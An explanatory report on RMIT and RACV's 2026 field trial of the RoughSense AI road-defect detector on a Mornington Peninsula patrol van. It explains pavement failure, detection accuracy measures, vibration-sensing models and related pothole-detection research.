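# The RMIT and RACV trial of AI road-defect detection in Victoria

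## What are road defects, and how does a crack become a pothole?

Since August 2026, RMIT University and the motoring club RACV have been testing RoughSense, which uses sensors and artificial intelligence to detect road damage, on Victoria's Mornington Peninsula, south of Melbourne. A roadside-assistance van carries the system on its ordinary rounds, and the driver flags defects by hand as a check. The trial runs until January 2027 (Flinos, *New pothole detection technology tested on peninsula*, 2026).

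RMIT is a public university in Melbourne, and its engineers lead the project. RACV, the Royal Automobile Club of Victoria, is a membership club that sells insurance and roadside help. It also campaigns on the state of the roads, partly through a survey of motorists whose results it published in *The most dangerous country roads in Victoria* (2026). The state and local councils maintain public roads, not RMIT or RACV. According to the Victorian Parliamentary Budget Office's *Victorian road network maintenance and repair* (2025), the state transport department looks after about 11% of Victoria's roughly 222,000 kilometres of road, mostly freeways and main roads, and councils look after about 60%. Most of the rest is tracks through parks and forests.

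RoughSense can identify cracking, rutting and emerging potholes, according to RACV's release on the trial, which Eco News published online as *‘POTHOLE PATROL’ PILOT HITS THE ROAD WITH AI-POWERED ROAD DEFECT MONITORING* (2026). All three appear at the road surface, but their causes often lie below it.

### The layers of a Victorian road

Engineers use the word pavement for all the built layers of a road, from the surface down to the prepared ground, or subgrade. (The Budget Office uses it only for the structural layers under the surface.) The surface keeps water out and gives tyres grip. The base, a layer of tightly packed crushed rock, sits under the surface, and the subbase, usually made of lower-grade rock, sits under the base. These two layers spread the weight of each wheel over a wider area, which reduces the pressure on the soil.

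Most of Victoria's main roads are surfaced with a sprayed seal, a thin film of hot bitumen (the sticky black residue of oil refining) with a layer of stone chips rolled into it. The chips are commonly between 7 and 14 mm across, and a single seal is about one chip thick. For chips of 10 mm or more, the bitumen should come between half and two-thirds of the way up the stone, according to the *Guide to Surface Inspection Rating* (2009) from VicRoads, then the state's road agency. If there is less bitumen, traffic pulls the stones out, and if there is much more, the road loses its texture. The seal adds almost no strength, so the crushed rock beneath it carries the traffic.

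In 2008, roads with a sprayed seal over loose crushed rock made up about 85% of the network that VicRoads managed, or some 19,000 kilometres, according to Midgley (2009) in *Ingredients of an Unbound Granular Pavement for a Successful Sprayed Seal*. This design is found mainly in Australia, New Zealand and South Africa, and models of road wear built for other conditions often fit Australian roads badly, as the National Transport Research Organisation explains in *The development of Australia’s flexible pavement road deterioration (RD) models*.

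The rock in these roads is "unbound", which means no cement or bitumen holds it together. Its strength comes from angular stones locking against each other, with a little cohesion from the finest particles. For heavily trafficked roads of this type, Midgley gives 200 mm of base on 200 mm of subbase, with more material beneath as the ground requires.

Asphalt, a ready-made mixture of stone, sand and bitumen that crews lay hot and roll flat, is more common in towns and on busy roads. The City of Port Phillip's standard drawing for inner Melbourne streets, *Local road asphalt pavement*, shows 40 mm of asphalt over crushed rock that ranges from 300 mm deep on strong ground to 550 mm on weak ground. VicRoads' *Selection and Design of Pavements and Surfacings* (2018) also defines pavements with far more asphalt, laid in several layers, and others made of concrete. A thin seal leaves the least material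 between the rain and the crushed rock.

Some Victorian clays swell when wet and shrink when dry, and this movement cracks the road from below. VicRoads requires a capping layer of stable soil or treated clay over such ground. It also warns designers that tree roots can dry out the clay around them and deform the pavement. Midgley reports that builders have had success replacing up to a metre of this clay.

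### Cracks, ruts and potholes

A road defect is damage to the road's surface or shape. VicRoads' *Pavements in Poor Condition* (2018) sorts defects into five broad groups: deformation, cracking, loss of surface texture, edge damage and potholes.

A crack is a partial or complete break in the road surface, and its pattern can help identify the cause. Crocodile cracking is a mesh of small polygons, mostly under 150 mm across, and usually appears where wheels run. It suggests that the pavement is too thin or too weak for its traffic, or that the surface has become brittle. According to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Guide to the Visual Assessment of Pavements*, it tends to begin as lengthwise cracks in the wheel path, which branch and join up as the loads continue. Block cracking has larger, roughly rectangular cells, from about 200 mm to more than 3 metres across, and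 often comes from shrinkage in a cemented layer underneath. A single crack straight across the road may sit above a joint or a shrinkage crack in the base. Nearly parallel cracks along the road suggest swelling clay or an edge weakened by moisture.

These patterns are only clues to the cause. In its 2009 guide, VicRoads lists several possible causes for every pattern and cautions that a visual rating does not establish why a road is failing. Finding out may take digging and testing.

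Rutting means lengthwise grooves pressed into the road where wheels run. Ruts form when material under the tyres is squeezed down or sideways. In a thick asphalt road, that material may be the asphalt itself. A sprayed seal is too thin to hold a deep groove, so a deep rut in a sealed country road has to come from the crushed rock or soil underneath. Ruts can form without any cracking. They also hold rainwater, which is a hazard to drivers and, if the surface cracks, can seep in where the wheels press hardest.

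A pothole is a hole, usually bowl-shaped, where the road surface has broken away and traffic has begun to carry off the material underneath. *Potholes are annoying & dangerous. Now they’re also political* (2026), a Victoria University article by the civil engineer Ehsan Yaghoubi, describes potholes as the visible symptom of deterioration inside the pavement. This is true of most potholes, but some start and stay near the surface. For example, water that seeps through cracked asphalt can break its bond with the layer beneath, and a sheet of the asphalt then peels off.

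### From crack to pothole

On a quiet country road, the process usually starts with age. Heat and oxygen harden bitumen, and a thin film hardens faster than a thick one, so a seal with small stones ages sooner than one with large ones. A 1998 survey that Midgley cites found average seal lives in Victoria of 7 years for 7 mm stone and 12 years for 14 mm stone. Hardened bitumen loses its hold on the stones and no longer flexes under a passing truck, so stones come away or fine cracks open.

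Water then gets into the crack. Jaspreet Pooni, a civil engineer at RMIT, calls moisture the main enemy of roads in *Futureproofing Victorian roads requires governments to think out of the box*. Some rain soaks in on its own, but tyres force in more as they roll over the wet crack. In asphalt, the water also weakens the bond between bitumen and stone, so the surface starts to loosen from within.

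The base determines what happens next. Dry crushed rock is strong because its stones grip each other. When water fills the gaps between them, a passing wheel presses partly on the water, and the pressure pushes the stones apart so they slide more easily. Midgley considers it inevitable that seals will crack and that maintenance will sometimes be late, and so recommends a dense, water-resistant base over a subbase at least ten times more permeable. Any water that gets through can drain downwards and out to the side. If the drains are blocked, or the base was poor to begin with, the water stays and softens the base.

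Traffic now removes material from below the surface. As a wheel crosses the soft spot, the surface bends down and squeezes the wet layer, and muddy water shoots up through the crack, carrying fine particles of rock and clay. Engineers call this pumping. Each wheel moves very little material, but thousands of wheels can leave a gap under the surface, and without the fine particles the remaining stones don't hold together as well. According to a 2022 article in The Conversation, cavities form under the asphalt, and the asphalt breaks after enough cars have passed over them.

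A pothole can form quickly once a seal or thin layer of asphalt has nothing firm under it. The surface bends further each time a wheel passes, its cracks join up, and tyres flick out the loose pieces. The hole collects water. Its edges have lost their support on one side, and every wheel that drops in hits the far edge on the way out. Yaghoubi notes that deterioration can accelerate once a small hole exists, but the article in The Conversation reports that some potholes stay the same size for years, while unusually deep or wide ones get worse fast.

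Potholes can also form without a cavity below the surface, when tyres force water into small crevices in the asphalt and the pressure chips pieces off the top. Many cracks never become potholes, because crews seal them. Timely patching and crack sealing keep the surface waterproof and reduce structural failures, according to the *Road Condition Assessment Manual* (2025) from WALGA, the association of Western Australian councils.

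The damage behind a pothole may build for months or years, according to Yaghoubi, although to drivers the pothole seems to appear overnight after heavy rain. IBTimes UK's *Could AI Spot Road Damage Before It Becomes a Pothole?* (2026) presents the purpose of the trial as detecting damage during that period. How early a van can do this depends on which signs of damage reach the surface, and when.

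### What a camera or a wheel can pick up

| Stage | From above | Through a vehicle's wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Bitumen hardens | Missing stones show; the hardening itself needs close inspection | Little or nothing |
| First cracks open | Visible if wide enough and well lit | Usually nothing |
| Water enters and the base softens | Hidden, apart from damp cracks | Nothing until the surface sinks |
| Fine material pumps out | Sometimes a pale stain beside the cracks; the cavity is hidden | Perhaps a shallow dip |
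| Surface breaks up | Visible | Often a rough patch or a jolt |
| Hole widens | Visible, though water can disguise its depth | A sharp jolt, if a wheel hits it |

The two columns overlap little in the early stages. A fine crack leaves the road level, so a tyre rolls over it with no change in the ride. VicRoads' 2018 note lists cracking among the defects less likely to affect road users' safety, and says that ruts, bulges and depressions can affect ride quality and vehicle stability. Early warning of cracking therefore has to come mainly from looking at the road.

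Ruts can be hard to detect. A groove of even depth can run a long way under a wheel without jolting it, because the wheel stays at much the same level. The driver may notice a tug on the steering, or standing water, well before any bump. A shallow rut may also be hard to see from directly above, since the surface inside it can be the same colour and texture as the rest of the lane.

Mark Orlando, who drives the trial van, told Flinos that motorists can struggle to spot some defects in wet weather, at night or on unfamiliar roads. Even in good light, a visual check shows only the surface. The visual rating in VicRoads' 2009 guide does not include the structural strength of the layers below, and dense asphalt can look unchanged for many years while its bitumen hardens. A fresh patch may also cover a base that is still wet and weak, in which case the hole is likely to come back.

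So neither method can directly detect much of the middle of the process, when the base softens and loses material. A system on a van has to infer this damage from cracks, slight changes in the road's shape, or a spot that is worse on each visit.

### Right and wrong reports

Any system that detects road defects will make mistakes. Counting them requires an independent record of the real defects on a stretch of road, such as one made by an inspector who has walked it. Researchers call this record the ground truth. A report that matches a real defect is a true detection. A report where there is no defect, perhaps because a shadow looked like a hole or the van hit a drain cover, is a false alarm. A real defect that the system doesn't report is a miss.

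Suppose a road has 20 real potholes, and a system makes 25 reports, each at a different place. Fifteen of the reports are correct. The other 10 are false alarms, and 5 potholes have gone unreported. Two measures follow:

- Precision is the share of reports that are real: 15 out of 25, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of real potholes that the system reports: 15 out of 20, or 75%.

Improving one of the two tends to worsen the other. If the engineers make the system report only the most obvious holes, false alarms fall and precision usually rises, but the system misses more potholes. If they make it more sensitive, it finds more of the 20 but also sends crews to more false alarms, such as shadows. Which error is worse depends on the use. A wasted inspection takes an hour or so, while a missed pothole on a fast road can have much more serious consequences.

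Both measures depend on the ground truth. To measure precision, someone has to check the places the system reported. Recall is harder to measure because someone also has to search the places where the system reported nothing. The number of reports alone, 25 in this example, is not enough to calculate either measure.

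## What did RMIT and RACV test, and what have they reported?

The "Pothole Patrol" pilot is a field test of one device, RoughSense, on one vehicle. RMIT's engineers fitted it to a van from RACV's Emergency Roadside Assistance service. The van works six days a week between Balnarring and Dromana on the Mornington Peninsula.

Almost all the public information about the pilot comes from the organisations that run it. The main account is RACV's release, which Eco News reproduced on 26 October 2026. IBTimes UK covered the trial a day later. On 3 November, Flinos repeated most of the release in the peninsula's local newspapers and added one useful figure. The three accounts agree, but they don't independently confirm the results.

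### The device and its route

RoughSense mainly uses video, satellite positioning (GPS), vehicle movement data and AI, according to RACV. The video shows the road surface, and the movement data record how the van responds to it. GPS gives each observation a location, so engineers can find the spot on a map and compare the observation with one from the next drive over the same stretch. The AI software turns these recordings into detections, or reports of possible defects.

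RACV has not named the sensor that supplies the movement data. Similar systems usually use an accelerometer, which measures changes in speed along an axis and so detects vertical jolts.

The release describes the system as working in "near real time", and the project lead, Amirali Khodadadian Gostar, said it processes data in real time. Either way, detections should be available during the drive or soon after, without an analyst first watching hours of video. It is unclear whether the system processes the video in the van or on a remote server. This affects how easily the system could be added to more vehicles, because processing video in the van allows it to send short reports instead of large video files.

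A patrol van is a convenient test vehicle because it is already on the road and nobody has to pay for special inspection trips. Gostar called it "a critical mechanism to test the effectiveness of our defect detecting device". But the van goes where vehicles break down, so it may use a main road several times in a day and not enter a particular side street for weeks. Frequent passes help engineers watch a defect change, but the van's records are not a complete survey of the peninsula's roads.

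### The driver's flags

According to RACV, the defects that the driver, Mark Orlando, flags by hand help to validate the technology's detections.

In principle, the check compares two records of the same drive. If Orlando and RoughSense both flag a pothole in the same place, the detection is probably right. If only RoughSense reports a defect, the engineers can examine whether the system raised a false alarm or Orlando missed the defect while watching the traffic. If only Orlando flags one, that suggests the system missed it.

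This check is likely to work better for potholes than for early damage. A driver notices a deep hole, often by feeling it. Fine cracks and shallow ruts are much harder to see at normal speed, and looking for them distracts from driving safely. If both Orlando and RoughSense miss a crack, comparing their records won't reveal it. An inspector on foot could find it, but neither RACV nor RMIT has mentioned such an inspection.

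Gostar says RoughSense combines sensors, satellite tracking, AI and "manual driver validation". If the driver's flags help the system decide what counts as a defect, they cannot also be an independent test of those decisions. Agreement between the driver and the system would also mean less if Orlando could see the system's alerts, since an alert might prompt a flag. The engineers could avoid both problems by keeping the driver's and the system's records separate until the end of a drive. They may already do so, but the published descriptions of the trial do not cover this.

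### Results from the first two months

In its first two months, from 21 August to 21 October 2026, RoughSense logged more than 300 defects over a thousand kilometres of road, according to RACV. According to Flinos, the data contained one distinct defect site for every 3.7 km driven. The word "distinct" suggests that the team counted each place with a defect only once, even if the system detected it several times.

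The two sets of figures nearly match. At one site per 3.7 km, 1,000 km of driving would give about 270 sites, a little under 300. Some sites may have had more than one defect, such as a pothole beside a patch of cracking, or the van may have driven slightly more than 1,000 km, since 300 separate sites at this rate would take 1,110 km.

Both explanations imply that the thousand kilometres is the distance the van drove, although RACV's wording could also mean a thousand kilometres of different roads. The van went over some stretches repeatedly, so the length of road RoughSense covered must be shorter than the distance driven. For example, ten trips along the same 5 km of road add 50 km to the distance driven but cover only 5 km of road. RACV has not given the length of road covered.

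A thousand kilometres is also a small total for a working patrol van. At six days a week, the van worked about 53 days in this period, so the total averages roughly 19 km a day. The van may have made short trips between jobs, or the system may not have recorded every trip.

RACV reports that defects were most common along the Frankston-Flinders Road corridor, through Tyabb, Hastings, Bittern and Balnarring. This road runs down the eastern side of the peninsula. The first three towns are north of Balnarring, so the van evidently worked beyond the area between Balnarring and Dromana. The corridor may be in worse condition than other roads nearby, but the van may also have used it more, giving the system more chances to find defects it had missed. RACV has not released the number of sites or the distance driven on each road, and both would be needed to separate these explanations.

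Hormoz Marzbani, RMIT's co-investigator on the project, said that repeat passes over the same stretch of road had identified worsening potholes, and that this demonstrated the value of continuous monitoring. A single inspection can't show how fast a pothole is growing. If RoughSense can measure growth reliably, maintenance crews could use this to decide which potholes to fill first. Marzbani did not say how many potholes had worsened, by how much, or over how many days. It is also unclear whether the evidence came from video, stronger jolts, or both.

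Marzbani also claimed more broadly that the technology can pre-empt problems by identifying subtle changes in the road surface before serious defects develop. The published results do not yet support this. Tracking a pothole as it worsens does not show that the system can detect damage before a pothole forms, and neither RMIT nor RACV has described a case in which RoughSense found a crack or rut that later became a pothole. Two months is a short time to observe this, since the damage behind a pothole can build for months or years. IBTimes UK nonetheless opened its article by reporting that the trial had used AI to detect early deterioration before potholes developed. RACV more carefully calls the system "capable of" identifying early signs.

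### Who built it and who ran the trial

RMIT leads the research. Its engineers bring the parts together into a working system, develop the AI that detects defects, and handle sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one judgement.

The two investigators' backgrounds fit different parts of this work. Gostar is a senior lecturer who supervises research in image processing, machine learning and multi-object tracking, according to the RMIT staff profile *Amirali Khodadadian Gostar*. Multi-object tracking means following many objects at once and deciding which new observation belongs to which object. A similar problem arises when a van returns to a road with several potholes. The profile also lists student projects on automatically assessing civil infrastructure and on using high-resolution images to find structural defects and estimate their severity.

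Marzbani, an associate professor, teaches vehicle dynamics and vibration. RMIT's *Hormoz Marzbani* lists a project on how a car's suspension behaves when a tyre loses contact with the road. This is relevant because a sensor inside a van measures a pothole's impact only after the tyre and suspension have changed it. Neither profile mentions RoughSense, so the profiles show the investigators' expertise but not the methods they chose for the trial.

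The company MetaSpatial contributes expertise in sensing hardware, system implementation, field testing and data display. Its director, Adam Chabok, said RoughSense demonstrated the value of combining industry expertise and university research to address road safety problems. The release on Eco News refers to industry collaborators "including" MetaSpatial, so other companies may also have taken part.

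RACV supported the trial with one of its vans and a patrol driver. James Williams, its head of public policy, linked the project to complaints about potholes and worn surfaces in the club's 2026 survey of motorists. He said the technology could support more targeted maintenance planning and investment decisions, and that governments should give such solutions "serious consideration". RACV campaigns for better roads, so this is partly the view of an advocate. Williams did not claim that the trial had changed any maintenance decision.

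Orlando said that drivers "can often see sections of road deteriorating long before they're repaired", and argued that finding hazards sooner could improve safety and reduce damage to vehicles. But the first remark suggests that some of the delay comes after people have noticed the damage, and a better detector alone would not remove that delay.

The project's stated aim is to help road managers (the state department or councils legally responsible for roads) move from reactive repairs to predictive and preventative maintenance. For example, they could seal cracks to try to prevent potholes instead of filling potholes after they form, and use predictions to choose which cracks to seal first. RACV expects this change to improve safety and lower maintenance costs, but the results from the first two months do not measure either.

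### The federal grant

RACV says the funding came from the "National Road Action Grant". This is probably a shortened name for the National Road Safety Action Grants Program, a federal scheme for projects other than road building. The Albanese Government's *Federal funding backs 58 new road safety awareness projects* describes grants of $20,000 to $1.5 million for road safety technology, research and education, totalling more than $29 million across the 58 projects.

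In August 2025, the National Road Safety Action Grants Program (2025) listed a grant of $1,495,127 to RMIT for the project "Enhancing Road Safety Through Fleet-Based Vehicle Sensor Technology ...". It is the largest of the 30 grants on the program's list of research and data projects.

Neither RoughSense nor RACV appears on the list, so the link is an inference. It is a strong one, because the recipient and subject both match and this is RMIT's only grant on the list. RMIT does not appear on the National Road Safety Action Grants Program's August 2025 list of technology and innovation projects, the other obvious place to look for a road sensor project.

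The project's dates also fit. A profile of Reza Hoseinnezhad, a professor of autonomous systems at RMIT, lists a project with the same title, running from 2025 to 2027 with money from the federal infrastructure department. RACV does not quote Hoseinnezhad, but the professor appears to work closely with Gostar, since both their profiles list research on undersea navigation and on an electronic seatbelt system.

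Hoseinnezhad's profile lists the funding as $1.25 million, about $245,000 less than the official figure, and does not explain the difference. The program's own list is the more reliable source for the size of the grant.

The project also seems to have moved from Bosch to RMIT. The National Road Safety Action Grants Program's February 2025 list shows the same title and amount, but gives the recipient as RMIT, "formerly Robert Bosch (Australia) Pty Ltd". Bosch is a German engineering group that makes car parts and vehicle sensors. The list gives no reason for the change, and by August the note about Bosch had been removed. RACV does not mention Bosch in its account of who developed RoughSense.

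These official lists state the project's aims only in its title. "Fleet-based" suggests many vehicles, and "in Australia" suggests a plan to cover more than one peninsula. If the match is right, the patrol van is one part of a larger project, and the $1.5 million covers more than putting RoughSense on a single van.

### Details missing from the public accounts

RACV's release and the press coverage leave out several details that a council or an independent engineer would need before relying on the system:

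- How many of the 300 defects were potholes, cracks or ruts, and how severe they were. The same total could describe 300 deep holes or 300 fine cracks.
- How many detections matched Orlando's flags, how many were false alarms, and how many flagged defects the system missed. Without these numbers, nobody outside the project can calculate precision or recall.
- Which camera and motion sensors the van carries, where they sit, how often they take readings, and how precisely the system can locate a defect.
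- What one unit costs to buy, install and run, including the cost of storing video and having people check the results.
- Whether any road manager received the data, and whether anyone repaired a site because of it.

The last gap affects road users most directly. The state transport department manages the peninsula's main roads, and Mornington Peninsula Shire, the local council, manages most of its other public streets. RACV names neither as a partner in the trial. A detection can lead to a repair only if the responsible road manager receives it and decides to act. RMIT and RACV could have reported the most dangerous potholes informally, as any motorist can, but they have not said that they did.

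## How does a moving van sense a defect through its wheels?

When a wheel drops into a pothole, it shakes the vehicle, and an accelerometer can record the shaking. Detecting defects reliably from that record is harder, because the van's speed, its suspension and the exact path of its tyres all change the signal. RMIT and RACV have not published the algorithm that RoughSense applies to its vehicle movement data, and there appears to be no other public description of it. Other engineers have described how they solve the same problem, but RoughSense may work differently.

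### A model of one corner of a van

Engineers usually start with the quarter-car model, which represents one wheel and the share of the vehicle it supports. The body is a weight at the top. A spring and a damper (the shock absorber, which keeps the body from continuing to bounce) connect it to the wheel. The tyre acts as another, much stiffer spring between the wheel and the road.

Two equations describe the motion, one for the body and one for the wheel:

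M y″ = −S(y − w) − C(y′ − w′)

m w″ = S(y − w) + C(y′ − w′) − T(w − h)

- y, w and h are the heights of the body, the wheel and the road under the tyre, each measured from its position when the vehicle stands on level ground.
- One prime means vertical speed, and two primes mean vertical acceleration.
- M is the mass of the body that this wheel carries, and m is the mass of the wheel, the tyre and their share of the axle.
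- S is the stiffness of the suspension spring, C the strength of the damper and T the stiffness of the tyre.

Both equations set mass times acceleration equal to force. If the gap between body and wheel is wider than usual, the spring pulls the body down and the wheel up. The damper resists any change in the gap. The tyre acts only on the wheel, pushing it up when the road rises and letting it fall when the road drops.

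The road appears in these equations only as h. A sensor in the cabin measures y″, the acceleration of the body, so the software has to work back from y″ to h.

The usual reference values describe the "Golden Car", a simulated vehicle that American researchers defined in the late 1970s. Sayers's *On the Calculation of International Roughness Index from Longitudinal Road Profile* gives them relative to the body's mass, with S/M at 63.3, C/M at 6.0, T/M at 653 and m/M at 0.15. The tyre is therefore about ten times as stiff as the suspension spring. With these values, the body naturally bobs about 1.2 times a second and the wheel bounces about 11 times a second.

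### Through a pothole

A van travelling at 60 km/h covers 16.7 m a second, so its wheel crosses a hole half a metre long in 0.03 seconds. Once the tyre passes the near edge, the suspension spring pushes the wheel down into the hole. In that time the Golden Car's wheel would fall about 2 cm if the hole were deep and its edges sharp. At 30 km/h the crossing would take twice as long, and the wheel would fall roughly 6 cm. A real tyre falls less because it rests on the edges for part of the crossing.

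The tyre then hits the far edge, which squashes it and throws the wheel upwards. The spring and damper pass some of the force to the van's body. An accelerometer in the cabin records a brief dip as the wheel falls, a sharp peak at the far edge, and smaller swings as the wheel and body settle. If the axles are 3 m apart, the rear wheel repeats the pattern 0.18 seconds later.

A sensor that samples 100 times a second takes only three readings while the wheel is in the hole. Those readings can reveal a jolt but show its shape only roughly, and the true peak may fall between two of them. The sensor would take one or two readings at 50 samples a second, and 11 at 380. The swings afterwards last longer, so the sensor takes more readings of them.

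The sensor's position also affects its readings. An accelerometer on the axle records the wheel's movement directly, while one in the cabin records movement that the suspension has softened. Singh, Garg and Goel, in *Enhancing Road Infrastructure Quality Assessment Through Low-Cost Inertial Sensors*, avoided this softening by fixing a phone to the frame of a bicycle without suspension. The rider kept the bicycle still for at least five seconds before each recording so the software could use gravity to work out which way was down. Without such a step, a tilted sensor mixes braking and cornering into its vertical readings.

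Vibration sensing works in the dark, but *From Cloud to Edge* (2026) notes that it detects a pothole only after a wheel has hit it and cannot measure the hole's size. The quarter-car model helps explain why it cannot measure size. A shallow hole hit at high speed and a deeper one hit at low speed can produce similar peaks, and the sensor does not register the part of the hole beside the tyre.

### Why a fine crack produces almost no jolt

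A tyre is too large to drop into a fine crack. A rigid wheel with a radius of 33 cm, resting on both edges of a crack 5 mm wide, would sink by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The same wheel could sink about 11 cm into a gap half a metre wide. Rubber bulges slightly into a crack, but the stone chips in an ordinary sprayed seal probably shake the van more than this does.

### The International Roughness Index

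The quarter-car model is also the basis of the International Roughness Index (IRI), the standard measure of roughness. Roughness is the unevenness along the line of travel that makes a vehicle move up and down. The World Bank established the index in 1986, after its researchers found in an experiment in Brazil that nearly all the roughness instruments then in use could give readings on a single scale.

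The calculation starts with the road's profile, a series of heights along one wheel track, no more than 300 mm apart. A computer averages the heights over 250 mm, partly to imitate the way a tyre bridges small gaps. This averaging turns a crack 5 mm wide and 20 mm deep into a dip of just 0.4 mm. The computer then runs the Golden Car over the smoothed profile at a simulated 80 km/h and adds up the movement of its suspension:

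IRI = (1/L) ∫ |y′ − w′| dt

L is the length of the road, and y′ − w′ is the speed at which the gap between body and wheel opens or closes. The vertical bars make this speed positive in both cases, so opening and closing don't cancel out. If the suspension moves a total of 0.3 m over 100 m of road, the IRI is 3 metres per kilometre. A perfectly flat road has an IRI of zero.

The simulated car and its speed never change, so the IRI describes the road and not the vehicle that surveyed it. Dedicated survey vehicles measure the road's profile with lasers. A van with only an accelerometer has to estimate the IRI from its own shaking.

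One way is to run a model of the vehicle backwards, calculating the road profile from the measured accelerations. *Output-only road roughness identification from vehicle axle accelerations* (2025) did this with accelerometers on the axles of a Nissan X-Trail and compared the result with a laser measurement. Its half-car model has a front and a rear wheel, so the body can pitch as well as bounce. Methods like this need accurate values for the vehicle's masses and spring stiffnesses.

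The IRI is poor at finding single potholes because it averages over distance. A hole that adds 0.2 m of suspension movement raises the IRI of a 100 m section by 2 metres per kilometre, which is easy to notice, but raises that of a 1 km section by only 0.2.

A simpler index has the same weakness. Ahmed (2026), in *Smartphone-based assessment of road surface roughness using accelerometer data and GIS mapping*, drove around a university campus in Northern Cyprus with an iPhone recording 50 readings a second. Ahmed squared the vertical accelerations in each group of 50, averaged them and took the square root. A result below 1.5 counted as smooth, and 2.5 or more as rough. Suppose 49 of the readings are 1 and a pothole raises the other to 10. The result is about 1.7, which counts as only "moderate", so software has to look for short peaks to find potholes.

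### MIT's taxis

RACV's pilot is nicknamed the Pothole Patrol, a name it shares with one of the first systems to sense road defects through a vehicle's wheels. *The Pothole Patrol*, a 2008 paper by Eriksson, Girod and colleagues, described a trial at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that used seven Toyota Prius taxis in Boston. Each carried GPS and an accelerometer that took 380 readings a second. The team fixed the accelerometers firmly to the dashboards after finding that a sensor on a loosely attached computer gave unpredictable results.

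A computer in each taxi cut the signal into windows of 256 readings, about two-thirds of a second each, and applied five filters:

1. It ignored windows in which the taxi was stationary or very slow, which removed slammed doors and most kerb ramps.
2. It removed slow changes in the signal, such as those from braking, turning or a gradual tilt of the sensor.
3. It discarded windows whose vertical peak was below a threshold.
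4. It discarded large vertical peaks that came with little sideways movement. A pothole usually hits one side of a car and rocks it, while a speed hump, railway crossing or bridge joint tends to lift both sides together.
5. It required a higher vertical peak at higher speeds, since even a small bump gives a fast car a large jolt.

To set the thresholds for the last three filters, the team drove known roads repeatedly while a passenger pressed a laptop key at each bump. This produced 280 labelled examples, including 63 potholes. The software tried many combinations of thresholds and scored each as the number of correct detections minus the square of the number of false alarms. This strongly favoured precision over recall, since ten false alarms cancelled out 100 correct detections. The team later added recordings from whole roads whose general condition it knew, which helped the detector reject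 bridge joints.

On labelled examples set aside for testing, 92.4% of the potholes the detector reported were real. Most of the rest were railway crossings. These examples contained far more potholes than ordinary driving does, so the team also ran the detector on three roads in good condition, where it flagged fewer than 0.2% of the windows of sensor data.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false detections when nearly all of the road is smooth. The taxis recorded 1.4 million windows in ordinary service. The team estimated that at most 0.15% of windows on good roads trigger a false alarm, which would mean up to 2,100 false alarms. The system made 4,131 detections in total, so up to about half could have been false.

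The team therefore accepted a site only if the taxis had detected it on at least four drives, which left 48 sites. When the researchers visited them, they found potholes or badly broken pavement at 39, which gives a precision of 81% for potholes. Three others had sunken manholes that needed repair, four were railway crossings or bridge joints, and traffic prevented a proper inspection of the last two. Eriksson and colleagues report that over 90% of the sites needed repair, which matches their counts only if those last two sites are left out.

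This rule reduced false alarms but also coverage. The taxis drove 9,730 km on 2,492 km of different roads, but only 174 km of road had ten or more passes. A pothole on a quiet street had little chance of being hit four times. Nobody searched the streets for potholes that the taxis had missed, so the study gives no recall figure for ordinary driving.

### What misleads an accelerometer

Manhole covers, speed humps and bridge joints can jolt a van as hard as a pothole does. The sideways test helps tell them apart, but it fails when a joint crosses the road at an angle or a manhole lies under one wheel. The MIT team suggested using a map to remove detections near known railway crossings and speed humps.

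Newer systems learn the difference from examples. Wu, Chen and Liang (2026) argue in *Edge-Cloud Collaborative Pothole Detection via Onboard Event Screening and Federated Temporal Segmentation* that no fixed threshold works well across different speeds, vehicles and road surfaces. Their system splits the task between the vehicle and a server. Software in the vehicle models normal vibration statistically and picks out anything unusual, aiming to miss as few potholes as possible. It sends the server only short recordings of the unusual vibrations, along with the vehicle's speed and location.

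A neural network on the server then labels every reading in a recording as normal road, manhole, speed bump or pothole. It can use the length and shape of the jolt and the way the vehicle settles, as well as the height of the peak. Because each reading has its own label, the network can mark both a manhole and a pothole when a vehicle crosses them in quick succession, whereas a single label for the whole recording would miss one. Wu and colleagues report that the system sends less unnecessary data from smooth roads and locates potholes more precisely. People still need to label examples for training, and the network could mislabel a feature missing from those examples.

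Changes in the van can also cause detection errors. If the body is 10% heavier, the same force from the suspension accelerates it about 9% less. A soft tyre spreads a blow over a longer time, which tends to lower the peak force. The same pothole could therefore seem smaller when the van carries more equipment, or larger after someone pumps up the tyres. Hard braking tips the van forward, and a sudden stop can leave a jerk in the data that the filters don't fully remove.

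The wheels also miss many holes. Two tyres, each about 20 cm wide, touch only a narrow part of a lane, and drivers steer around potholes they can see. This may be a particular problem on the Mornington Peninsula, because Mark Orlando is looking for defects to flag and has good reason to avoid hitting them. A pass without a jolt therefore does not show that the road is sound. Eriksson and colleagues saw a benefit in this bias, because the holes that drivers can't easily avoid are more likely to be detected and are often the most urgent.

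### Smartphones on Melbourne roads

Monash University has tested vibration sensing closer to the peninsula. Yihai Fang's team fitted phones to about 25 vehicles and collected data on Melbourne roads for two months, with 22 student drivers, according to the university's *Cars carrying smartphones help cities spot rough roads sooner*. The team varied the cars and the positions of the phones, and Fang said that phones supported by deep learning could reliably capture roughness across these differences. The trial measured roughness, although the article opens with potholes, and the article gives no error rates.

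Related work by Fang's group supports a more cautious view. NTRO's *Characterising pavement roughness using smartphone-collected vehicle response data* compares three commercial phone apps with a professional survey vehicle. On sealed roads, the apps' estimates accounted for 50 to 70% of the variation in the reference IRI (R² of 0.5 to 0.7). They were less reliable on gravel. Speed, vehicle type and phone mount affected two of the three apps.

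The researchers then put four kinds of phone mount on a vibrating platform in a laboratory. The mounts exaggerated vibrations between 7 and 20 cycles a second, a range that includes the frequency at which a wheel naturally bounces. On a 1.05 km drive, a correction reduced the differences between mounts, but a phone on a short arm still exaggerated some vibrations.

The group also developed a method that uses the vehicle's weight and suspension to reconstruct the road profile. Its IRI estimates had an R² of 0.72. The researchers trained and checked this method with real road profiles but simulated vehicle movements, so results from real cars could be worse.

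Two apps can give very different roughness readings even on the same phone. For *Multi-Modal Assessment of Road Roughness Using Smartphone Applications, Acceleration, and Passenger Ratings* (2026), Certad, Aghanouri and colleagues ran two IRI apps at once on a round trip from Linz in Austria to Cluj in Romania. Over 381 km of analysed road, one app gave an average IRI of 1.15 metres per kilometre and the other 4.26. The two apps' readings tended to rise and fall together, but the gap between them widened on rougher roads. Both sets of readings were only weakly and inconsistently related to the vertical acceleration recorded by a separate sensor fixed to the car's chassis. The researchers had no laser profile, so they could not establish which app was more accurate.

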